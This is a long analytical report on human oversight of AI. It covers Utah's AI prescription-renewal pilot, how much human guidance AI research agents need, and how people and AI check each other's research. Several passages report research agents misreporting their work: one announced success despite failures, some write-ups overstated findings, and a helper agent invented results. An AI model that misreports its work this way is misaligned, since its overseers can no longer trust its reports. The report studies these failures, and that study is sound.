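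In phase three, sampling could take a long time to reveal a rare problem. If the AI handled 5,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000, it would make about 5 serious errors a month. A 10% sample would include at least one of them in only about 41% of months, and a 5% sample in about 23%. Complaints and reports of harm might reveal others, but patients may not connect a later illness with a renewal.

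### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service opened, and argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. A physician may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works, and a patient who keeps getting refills without such checks could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

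The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still reviewed every renewal. They added that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time, and invited the board to examine the results.

The state's answer is a good reason not to stop phase one, since a physician has to approve every renewal. But it doesn't address the board's objection to phases two and three, when patients could receive a drug before any physician had looked at the request. The officials wrote that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but didn't say what results would show that.

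The dispute led to changes. The Office set up a joint working group with the board, and its May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. According to the state's later slides, one drug has been removed from the list, the requirements for health records have been improved, and there are new terms on liability.

The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its original 12-month term ran until 24 October, and the agreement allowed one extension of up to a year if Doctronic asked at least 30 days before the term ended. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* on 9 October that the wider programme had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement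 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months from the day its AI becomes available to customers.

### Should a physician always have the final say?

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack proper physician oversight, because medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". The American College of Physicians agrees that AI should support physicians' judgment, not replace it. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, and even then wants appropriate physician oversight.

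The argument from context is strongest when the physician knows the patient. A refill request can reveal that a patient's condition is getting worse, and Mello notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. In phase one, however, the reviewing physician works from the file the AI prepared. They can ask for a laboratory result, but otherwise have little context that the AI lacks.

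Accountability doesn't necessarily require a physician's approval either, because the law could hold the company responsible. Utah's arrangement initially left gaps in the accountability of both the physician and the company. The state agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the AI. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but the Office still wanted the malpractice clause removed and the limit lifted for renewals, in case Doctronic used them in court.

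Supporters of delegation compare the AI with the care people actually get. The Office points out that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law from an advocacy group, treats staff shortages and waiting times as present harms to weigh against the risks of AI. It is fair to ask for this comparison, but the pilot doesn't yet provide the evidence for it. At three months the Office had no robust evidence of benefits and had postponed measuring most of them until later phases. The Office also concedes in its memo that a pharmacist who knows the patient, or an emergency doctor who can examine them, has information that an AI lacks in a typed conversation.

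A third position is that a physician's final say can make decisions worse. The kidney disease trial, in which GPT-5 alone was more accurate than doctors who saw its suggestions, supports this for diagnosis. Whether it holds for prescription renewals depends on how often physicians stop bad renewals and how often they delay good ones.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system at A3 could comply if someone were able to step in. If a prescription reaches the pharmacy within minutes, that person would have very little time to stop it.

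In Utah, the first physician questioned 65 of the AI's renewals per 1,000 requests. The second physician agreed with about 22 of these objections and considered the other 43 prescriptions fit to renew. If the second physicians were right, review would delay roughly two sound renewals for every questionable one it stopped. Review is worth doing if wrongly continuing the drug is more than twice as harmful as a delay, which is plausible for a blood thinner but unlikely for a vitamin.

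The right amount of human authority could therefore differ from drug to drug. Under the Office's May memo, for example, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician, and every patient on these drugs would have to see one after about 90 days.

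## How much human guidance do AI research agents need?

An AI research agent uses a language model and software tools to carry a project from a question to a written paper. It searches the literature, proposes hypotheses, designs an experiment, writes and runs the code, interprets the results and drafts the text. A research project takes dozens of decisions, and a mistake in an early one can make all the later work useless. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, points out that in early systems of this kind, people only set the question and judged the final output.

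AI research agents have often done poorly without human guidance. When Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six agents attempt four machine learning papers, three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. An experimental conference that required AI first authors accepted the fourth. An attentive supervisor might have caught the agents' recurring faults, such as announcing success despite obvious failures and designing weak experiments.

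A supervisor can step in at almost any point and for different reasons. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials research, sorts human interventions by their role. The examples in the table are invented.

| Role | Example from a project on battery materials |
|---|---|
| Initial specification | "Find a cheaper electrode coating, using at most 500 hours of computing" |
| Domain clarification | "This compound breaks down in damp air" |
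| Goal steering | "From now on, cost matters more than capacity" |
| Method constraint | "Don't use this simulation method for metals" |
| Escalation | Two simulations disagree, and a person decides which to trust |
| Termination | A person stops the project or sends it in a new direction |

In the *MatHarness* case study, people decided which hardware would run each calculation, limited which programs the agent could shut down on shared machines, and fixed a crash that recurred whenever a run resumed. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a study of agents working on a search problem in telecoms, calls such help "babysitting". Simply counting interventions would give restarting a crashed program the same weight as changing the hypothesis.

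### A checkpoint after every step

Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of guided and unguided research agents in *Agent Laboratory*. In autonomous mode, a person supplies an idea and the agents do everything else. In co-pilot mode, the agents also stop at a checkpoint after each subtask, such as the literature review or data preparation. The researcher then either lets them continue or makes them repeat the subtask with notes on what to change.

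Outside reviewers gave the co-pilot papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for autonomous papers. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, average about 5.9. The co-pilot papers scored higher than the autonomous ones for quality and soundness, but about the same for significance and contribution. The sample was tiny. The averages for each type of topic are all multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with four participants.

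The researchers who guided the agents were less impressed than the outside reviewers. They reported difficulty getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind, even with a checkpoint after every step.

Schmidgall and colleagues also had AI reviewers score the autonomous papers. The AI reviewers gave them an average of 6.1, compared with 3.8 from people. Several later comparisons of guided and unguided agents rely on AI judges.

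### Seven levels of involvement

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, published a more detailed comparison in May 2026. Their system works through 23 stages in three phases:

1. **Discovery.** The system narrows the question, then searches and screens the literature. Three agents with different roles debate possible hypotheses, and a fourth combines their views into two to four that an experiment could refute.
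2. **Experimentation.** The system designs the experiment, then writes, runs and repairs the code. Three more agents debate the results. The system then continues, adjusts the experiment or returns to the hypotheses.
3. **Writing.** The system drafts and revises the paper, and checks its numbers against the experiment logs and its references against scholarly databases.

The researchers ran the whole process on ten machine learning topics in each of seven modes. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The published averages and acceptance rates leave out runs that produced no valid paper, so the last column shows acceptance rates recalculated with those runs counted as failures.

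| Mode | When guidance arrives | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
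| CoPilot | All six points in the Pre- and Post-Experiment modes | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that guidance at a few important points (CoPilot) consistently beats both full autonomy (Full-Auto) and approval of every stage (Step-by-Step). CoPilot ranked first on quality and acceptance. But when failed runs are counted, it produced seven acceptable papers and Step-by-Step produced five, a difference that could easily be luck. CoPilot's lead over Full-Auto, which produced two, is harder to attribute to luck. If those two modes were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

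The difference in quality scores is more convincing. On topics where both modes being compared produced a paper, CoPilot scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step and 3.21 higher than Full-Auto, so the missing papers don't explain its lead.

However, the researchers ran each mode only once per topic, and research agents' results vary unpredictably between runs. In a separate test, they ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best paper. This produced a paper on each of the ten topics, with an average score of 5.62. That was higher than Step-by-Step's average from single runs, although only three papers reached the acceptance score. Choosing the highest of three scores inflates the average, but a laboratory might still get part of the benefit of guidance by running the agent again. Each run costs about $3 to $15 in model use, which is cheap compared with a scientist's time.

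Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The paper's table gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while its text gives 19 and 29. Extra pauses and repeated stages might account for the difference.

### A scripted expert and an AI judge

According to the appendix, the researchers scripted the "expert" interventions and the software inserted them at the relevant stages, so no live researcher guided these runs. In Step-by-Step, most of the interventions were simple approvals.

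The experiment therefore can't show that a scientist who reviews every stage does worse than one who reviews six. A real scientist might tire after a dozen approvals and miss something important, or might notice an error at a stage where the script contained only an approval.

Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". By their description, every mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, and Step-by-Step covered all six of CoPilot's. If so, Step-by-Step differed mainly in having 17 more stages of approvals, most of which contained no guidance. It is hard to see why these would lower quality by two points, so chance or some other difference in how the modes ran is at least as plausible an explanation.

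The quality scores need similar caution. For the one topic the paper describes in detail, they come from stage 20, the system's own quality check, and CoPilot's script included guidance at that stage. The comparison would favour CoPilot if the AI judge gave higher scores for qualities specified in the script, such as modest claims. Scoring every paper too high by the same amount wouldn't distort the comparison.

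The scores can mislead. When the researchers switched off the component that compares a paper's numbers with the experiment logs, the number of acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten. People then inspected those five and found that three contained numbers that appeared in no log.

The same paper includes a test on 25 topics that covers only the experiments and their analysis. Two AI judges marked the work against a detailed rubric for each topic. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, a much smaller gap than in the comparison of whole papers. An earlier system, AI Scientist v2, scored 0.419 with the same language model, so the design of the system made more difference on this test than human guidance did.

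### A finished paper that answered nothing

One of the ten topics, cross-validation, shows more clearly what guidance can add. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the available data and testing it on the rest. The agent had to find out which way of dividing the data works best for choosing a model when data are scarce.

In Full-Auto mode, the system tested eight strategies and measured exactly zero bias and zero variance for each. It wrote up the results anyway, in a paper that scored 4.0. The numbers passed the automatic check because they were real measurements from the logs, but eight identical results can't show which strategy to use.

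In CoPilot mode, the system received scripted instructions to make sure that the strategies gave different results and to claim only what the logs supported. The script also included a question about whether leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a separate model for every data point, would fit the time limit. The system compared nine procedures, found differences between them and stated the study's limitations in a paper that scored 8.0.

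The timing mattered here because the request affected the experiment itself. A comment on the finished draft could have led to a more honest account of the empty result in the first paper, but the comparison would still have been missing.

This case may still overstate what a scientist would contribute. An instruction to check for identical results is easy to write after seeing the unguided run fail, but a scientist without that hindsight might not think of it. The software had also flagged the identical conditions and the zero variance by itself, then carried on. A rule that stopped the run at that warning would have prevented the empty paper without any human expertise, although someone might still have had to work out what was wrong.

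### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Fixed checkpoints can interrupt a researcher when nothing is wrong and miss a problem that arises between them. Liu and colleagues offer an alternative called SmartPause, which works as follows:

1. At each stage, the system estimates how uncertain it is.
2. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system pauses and shows the decision to the researcher.
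3. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past responses. The system pauses more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrides it, and proceeds alone at stages where the researcher nearly always approves.

SmartPause applies selective automation to the stages of one project. Like other selective automation, it can miss errors made with high confidence. It would have helped in the cross-validation project only if its uncertainty estimate had taken the zero-variance warning into account.

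The adaptive threshold adds another risk, because the system treats an approval as evidence that the stage went well. If a busy researcher approves everything unread, the system will stop pausing for approval. Occasional random pauses at trusted stages would let the researcher find errors there, but only if they read what they approve. CoPilot included SmartPause along with its six fixed points, but the researchers did not test SmartPause separately, so its contribution is unknown.

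*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which one agent decides, after each round of research, whether to continue or ask the user. It asks the user when the question has several possible meanings, the next steps lead in incompatible directions, the hypothesis already has stable support, or more work would add little. A confidence threshold might not trigger some of these questions, because an agent could be certain of its facts and still not know which of two sound directions the researcher would prefer.

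### One sentence or a detailed brief

AutoResearchClaw mostly varied when guidance arrived. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, varied how specific it was. In their study, from Meta in October 2026, an agent had to create a benchmark, a set of test problems for other AI agents. Their procedure, AutoBenchmark, runs for ten rounds:

1. The agent, which uses Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, writes ten tasks with reference solutions and marking criteria.
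2. Two AI models attempt the tasks.
3. Five AI judges check whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, is correct, is solvable, is useful and is sound overall.
4. The agent revises the hardest version so far that passed all five judges.

The researchers compared four levels of human guidance. At the lowest, the agent got only general rules and chose its own topic. At the second, a person stated the aim in one sentence. At the third, a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. At the fourth, the person also gave advice between rounds.

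They then tested Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in building the benchmarks, on the best version from several runs. A lower score means a harder benchmark. One benchmark, Rebuttal Bench, tests whether an AI can tell if a scientist's reply really answers a reviewer's criticism. Another, Graveyard Bench, tests whether an AI proposes research ideas that have already failed.

| Guidance | Claude Opus 5 on Rebuttal Bench | Claude Opus 5 on Graveyard Bench |
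|---|---|---|
| One-sentence aim | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed direction and selected sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the benchmark that the agent built unaided. That score comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose itself, so the subject could explain some of the difference. In another unaided run, the agent might have picked a harder subject.

The comparison between a one-sentence aim and detailed direction is fairer, because both runs produced a benchmark for the same purpose. On Rebuttal Bench, Claude's score was 17.2 points lower with detailed direction, and Muse Spark's own score fell further, from 84.4 to 43.5. On Graveyard Bench, Claude's score fell by 6.3 points, less than one of the ten tasks is worth. Detailed direction also came with a selection of sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources.

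A benchmark can be hard without being good, since an agent could lower every score by writing impossible tasks. The procedure therefore requires the agent's own solution to score at least 0.9 out of 1 before any other model attempts the tasks. The judges also caught faults that the scores would not have revealed, such as answers leaked into files the tested models could read. But Muse Spark did both the building and the judging, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

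The effect of later advice is clearest on a third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, in which an AI must fix programming errors that make a model worse without causing a crash. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run into two copies and let one continue unaided. They gave the other copy three instructions: make the tasks take several hours, build them from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by testing how the repaired program behaves.

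Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the guided copy's best benchmark and 88.1 on the unaided copy's. Nemotron, a model outside the loop, scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively. Both copies had the same subject, sources and first five rounds, so these cannot explain the gap. However, this is only one pair of runs, and Li and colleagues expect the benefit of guidance to change as models improve.

### Guidance that adds nothing or gets in the way

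Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found little difference between a guided and an unguided paper from their system, PaperClaw, in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*. They report a tie at 7.0 out of 10 in the text, but their table gives the unguided paper 6.5. The two papers scored equally for soundness and experimental rigour, and differed most in clarity. Because the papers were on different topics and an AI judge marked both, the half-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of guidance.

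Another unguided PaperClaw draft stalled before it had any measured results, and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs, which is plausible, but testing it would require a guided version of the stalled project. Their scores can't be compared directly with those in the AutoResearchClaw study, because the papers and marking rules differ. Their judge gave AutoResearchClaw's public example papers 4.3 overall, while CoPilot papers received 7.27 in the AutoResearchClaw study.

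*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger test of human direction. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that make small language models less prone to faults such as deception and flattery. In 30 runs, the agents started from an idea by an experienced AI safety researcher. They had to try it faithfully and then improve it, but could drop it for something clearly better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results.

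Agents that had a clear target and earlier work to draw on gained nothing from one more expert suggestion about where to begin. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean human ideas are useless, because both sets of agents had read the published literature. People had also chosen the benchmarks that defined success.

The suggestions were also expensive. Researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea, at $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. At those rates, eight hours of a researcher's time costs as much as 300 hours of an agent's, not counting the cost of the computers that train the models.

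Wen, Qiu and colleagues got a more mixed result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers as a guide. The group progressed faster and reached a higher final score when each agent started with a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few popular approaches.

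The same researchers found that prescribing the agents' work step by step often made the results worse. This is the most direct evidence that human direction can do harm, but the experiments were preliminary and the researchers give no figures. They suggest that a fixed workflow deprived the agents of useful flexibility, such as running a test that takes few resources before one that takes many.

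The benefit of assigned directions seems to conflict with the later null result from Chen and colleagues. This may be because Wen and colleagues spread a group of agents over different approaches, while Chen and colleagues anchored each run to one idea. But Chen and colleagues also found that runs with more varied ideas did not do better. Their agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, so they may have needed less help finding a good direction.

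*Pando* (2026), a study of methods for examining how AI models work internally, includes a log in which two human suggestions failed to help a research agent. The agent received 22 human inputs over 25.5 hours. After 49 experiments, the researchers encouraged it to pursue "ground-breaking ideas from first principle", and it spent the next 4.5 hours on new approaches, all of which lowered performance. They also urged it to try a method that it had already considered and put aside, but this did not help.

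None of the 22 inputs pointed the agent towards any of its nine breakthroughs, though one gave it permission to edit more of the code, which made an early breakthrough possible. There was no second run without the suggestions, so nobody knows how the agent would have used the 4.5 hours. The failed experiments at least ruled out several approaches.

Even a casual suggestion can strongly affect what an agent does. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the researchers let the agent choose every hypothesis, but once gave it five directions as examples. The agent then tried adaptations of all five. A scientist who wants an agent's independent ideas should probably ask for them before offering examples, just as a doctor who wants an independent second opinion from an AI should withhold their own diagnosis.

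### What to tell an agent, and when

Three of AutoResearchClaw's modes had three human interventions each, so we can compare the timing of the interventions. The system produced three acceptable papers in ten runs when all three interventions came before the experiment, and three when they all came after. Gate-Only, which had two before the experiment and one at the end, produced five. These differences could be due to chance, but the reasons for failure differed between modes.

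Early guidance made the experiments feasible. On one topic, the script cut the plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But average quality rose only 0.25 points over Full-Auto, and Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain to a lack of later guidance to keep the paper's claims within its evidence.

Late guidance could improve the claims only if there were results to write about. Four of the ten runs with only late guidance produced no valid paper. Of the 13 invalid runs across all seven modes, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without usable measurements. Some of these runs lacked software or data, and others had plans too ambitious for the time available.

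Guidance halfway through SilentTrain Bench worked much better because the agent still had five rounds to rebuild the tasks. Advice comes too late when the agent can no longer redo the work the advice is about. A checkpoint after the experiment is therefore more useful if the researcher can send the project back to the design stage instead of only correcting the text.

A researcher with an hour to spare could use part of it to review the experimental plan and the results of a small pilot. In the cross-validation project, piloting two strategies before the full experiment might have shown that they gave identical results. The researcher could use the rest of the hour to compare the main claims with the results before the agent writes the paper, which would still need a separate check once finished.

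The researcher should also use the time to supply information that the agent doesn't have. The useful instructions for SilentTrain Bench specified how to build and mark the tasks, whereas a request for ground-breaking ideas gave the *Pando* agent no information about its problem. Some guidance is valuable even though it won't raise a score. When the *Pando* agent proposed changing the inputs to the model it was studying, the researchers told it that this would break the rules of the test. The change might have improved the score, but the score would no longer have been relevant to the research question.

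The need for such guidance probably depends on how well an automatic score captures the goal. The safety agents could test each idea against several benchmarks, so they could discover a poor starting point on their own. When the task was to write a benchmark, a low score could mean a hard problem, a broken task or a faulty marking scheme, and detailed direction helped more. The two studies also differed in many other ways, including the models and the kind of guidance. A better test would give live researchers the same hour to guide the same agent, vary when they could spend that hour, and have the papers judged by people who don't know when the guidance was given.

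## How well do people and AI check each other's research?

Even a well-guided research agent can get a wrong result, so someone has to check its work. The errors a checker can catch depend on the information available. Someone comparing a number with its source study can look up the right answer, but the reader of a finished paper usually has only a description of the experiments.

| Arrangement | What the checker can see | What can stay hidden |
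|---|---|---|
| AI extracts data from studies and a person verifies | The extracted data and the original study | Facts the AI left out, unless the person looks for them |
| AI comments on a peer reviewer's report | The report and the paper | Whether the experiments happened as described |
| A person judges an agent's finished work | The paper or other output, and sometimes the code and logs | Different faults that produce the same output |
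| A program checks a formal proof | Every step of the proof | Whether the theorem is the one people meant |

### Copying data out of studies

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and often combines their results. Reviewers must first extract data from each study, such as the number of patients, the dose and the outcomes. Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Teams with less time often have one person extract the data and another check them, and a language model can replace the person who extracts.

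Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods of extracting data during six real systematic reviews. In one, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did all the work. The comparison covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies, and the people who judged the extracted data didn't know which method had produced them.

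| | Claude extracts, a person verifies | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of reported data correctly extracted) | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The average study had about 148 pieces of data, so the team using Claude got about 13 of them wrong and the other team about 16. Each team made about four major errors.

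The saving in time is more persuasive than the gain in accuracy. The published confidence intervals match a calculation that treats all 9,341 answers as independent, but several errors in one study may have the same cause, such as a confusing table, so the intervals may be too narrow. Judging errors was also partly subjective. The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of the data, but their error rates add up to only 20%, so both answers must have been acceptable in some cases.

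Other studies also found time savings, but they provide less evidence about accuracy. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction plus human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by people. In a randomised crossover trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, extraction took 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. All 20 answers in that trial were correct, so the task was too easy to show which method makes fewer mistakes.

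When nobody checks their work, models extract some kinds of data much less accurately than others. Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, had eight models extract 186 variables from 2,179 psychology studies. Accuracy was excellent for 12% of the variables and unacceptable on every measure for 20%. It varied more between variables than between models and was lower for the numbers used to calculate effect sizes, on which a review's conclusions depend. In a health economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, about a quarter of the extracted cost data were wrong, and the AI did not extract all the data correctly from any study.

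Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a review team could still test the AI on a few studies, then spend most of its checking time on the variables the AI gets wrong.

People checking a list of extracted data can also easily miss omissions. Missing data were the most common error in both of Gartlehner and colleagues' methods. Someone who compares each entry with the study will notice a wrong dose, but may not notice that a side effect reported in the study is missing from the list. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, proposes that a person and an AI each extract the data separately and a second person compare the results. An omission by one of them then shows up as a disagreement. This saves less time, because a person still has to do a full extraction.

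It also can't reveal a mistake that both make. A trial planned in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) has the same limitation. It will compare two ways of extracting data from 100 clinical trials, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed by human verification and the other using people alone. An adjudicator will look up the correct answer only when the two methods disagree, so the trial will miss any error common to both.

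The human answers can also be wrong when the AI's are right. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared language models with a human-compiled dataset covering 536 COVID-19 models. The paper notes that when two language models give the same answer but the dataset gives a different one, the dataset may be inconsistent. Rechecking those cases and a random sample of the answers where the language models and the dataset agree would give a better estimate of the error rate.

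### AI feedback for peer reviewers

An AI can check peer reviewers' work. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, a randomised study at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. After a reviewer submitted a report, a system built from several language models checked it for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer optional suggestions. Automated tests blocked feedback that seemed unreliable.

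The researchers randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews for this feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average, and they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions in total. Researchers who compared the original and revised reviews without knowing which was which preferred the revised one in 89% of comparisons. Reviewers selected for feedback also had longer discussions with the papers' authors. The feedback had no significant effect on the share of papers accepted.

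The 89% applies only to reviewers who chose to revise. If it holds for everyone who revised, about 24% of the reports that received feedback improved, and some of those reviewers might have revised anyway. A clearer report is useful to a paper's authors, but it doesn't necessarily judge the paper more accurately. If a reviewer complained that an experiment was missing, the AI could search the paper for it, but it couldn't tell whether the experiments in the paper had gone as described.

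The result on acceptance doesn't show whether the conference made better decisions, because the feedback could have led reviewers to choose better papers without changing the share accepted. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its decisions were by having two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Repeating the experiment with AI feedback for both committees would show whether the feedback makes decisions more consistent, though both committees could still accept a bad paper.

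### Experts judge an agent's finished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. These reviewers knew far more about the questions than an ordinary reviewer would. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data given to a model have changed in character since its training.

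Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed all but one of the technical faults they encountered. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The researchers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned these ideas too quickly, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the study on changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

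The agent's own AI reviewer had made almost the same objection, pointing out that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not rule out all others. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewers the agents set up never recommended acceptance. Their reviews did little good because the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. The agents also gave serious objections about the same weight as the many minor ones.

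Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they caution that both papers it reviewed were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Testing whether an AI reviewer can recognise good research would require giving it sound papers too.

The human grades also have limits, because the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. They graded only two papers, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults. Newer models may do better, but they still fall short on some open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, neither model met the standard the group sets for its employees.

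An agent's account of its results can also mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test, in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, but their write-ups overstated what they had found. Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the human method's improvement for comparison, which a reader with only the write-ups would have lacked.

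The agents in the Kirgis study were more honest. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no sign in the code or logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. In five logged cases, however, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had been told to double-check its helpers, caught all five before they reached the paper.

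Such checks need more than the finished paper. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with public code. Only 38% came with the random seeds or the records of a run that someone would need to reproduce it. (A seed is the starting value for a program's random choices.)

Checking also takes time. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If a careful review took four hours, one person would need ten working weeks to review them all, even without rerunning any experiments.

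### Why different faults can look the same

In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied what happens when a person sees only an agent's output. They asked a coding agent to create a 3D scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A person looked at the finished picture, not the code, and told the agent what was wrong. Every object had to be present, plausibly sized, on the ground and not overlapping any other.

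In one series of attempts, the feedback sent the agent in a circle:

1. The agent's program checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since trees and cars stand on the ground, every position counted as a collision, and the program ran out of time before placing them.
2. The person reported that objects were missing. The agent rewrote the placement code but left the house out of the collision checks, so objects overlapped.
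3. The person reported the overlap. The agent went back to checking for collisions with everything, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

The agent never produced a fully correct scene in 30 runs, even when it had detailed instructions about which algorithm to use. After Wang and Wang told it to leave the ground out of the collision checks, it succeeded in all three new tests.

The person's comments were accurate, but the comments couldn't identify the fault. Trees might be missing because the program never loaded them, put them below the ground, or ran out of time. All three faults produce the same picture, so feedback based only on the picture couldn't distinguish between them, however carefully the person looked. If the three causes were equally likely, an agent that chose one to repair would have a one in three chance of being right. A log entry showing that the program had run out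 of time would identify the cause.

The experiment had one human evaluator and one kind of task. The unsuccessful groups stopped after two rounds of five runs, while the successful tests had up to three rounds, so extra time may have helped. More importantly, the researchers already knew the fault when they wrote the successful instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could use the missing information, but not that a person reading the logs would have found it.

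Output alone can be enough to repair a simpler fault. In *AIChipBench* (2026), an agent that saw only the first wrong output repaired a planted error in a chip design. It made the same one-line change as an agent that could see the design's internal state, and the repaired design passed five further tests. Each setup was run only once, but the result fits Wang and Wang's view that output-only feedback works when a symptom points fairly directly to its cause.

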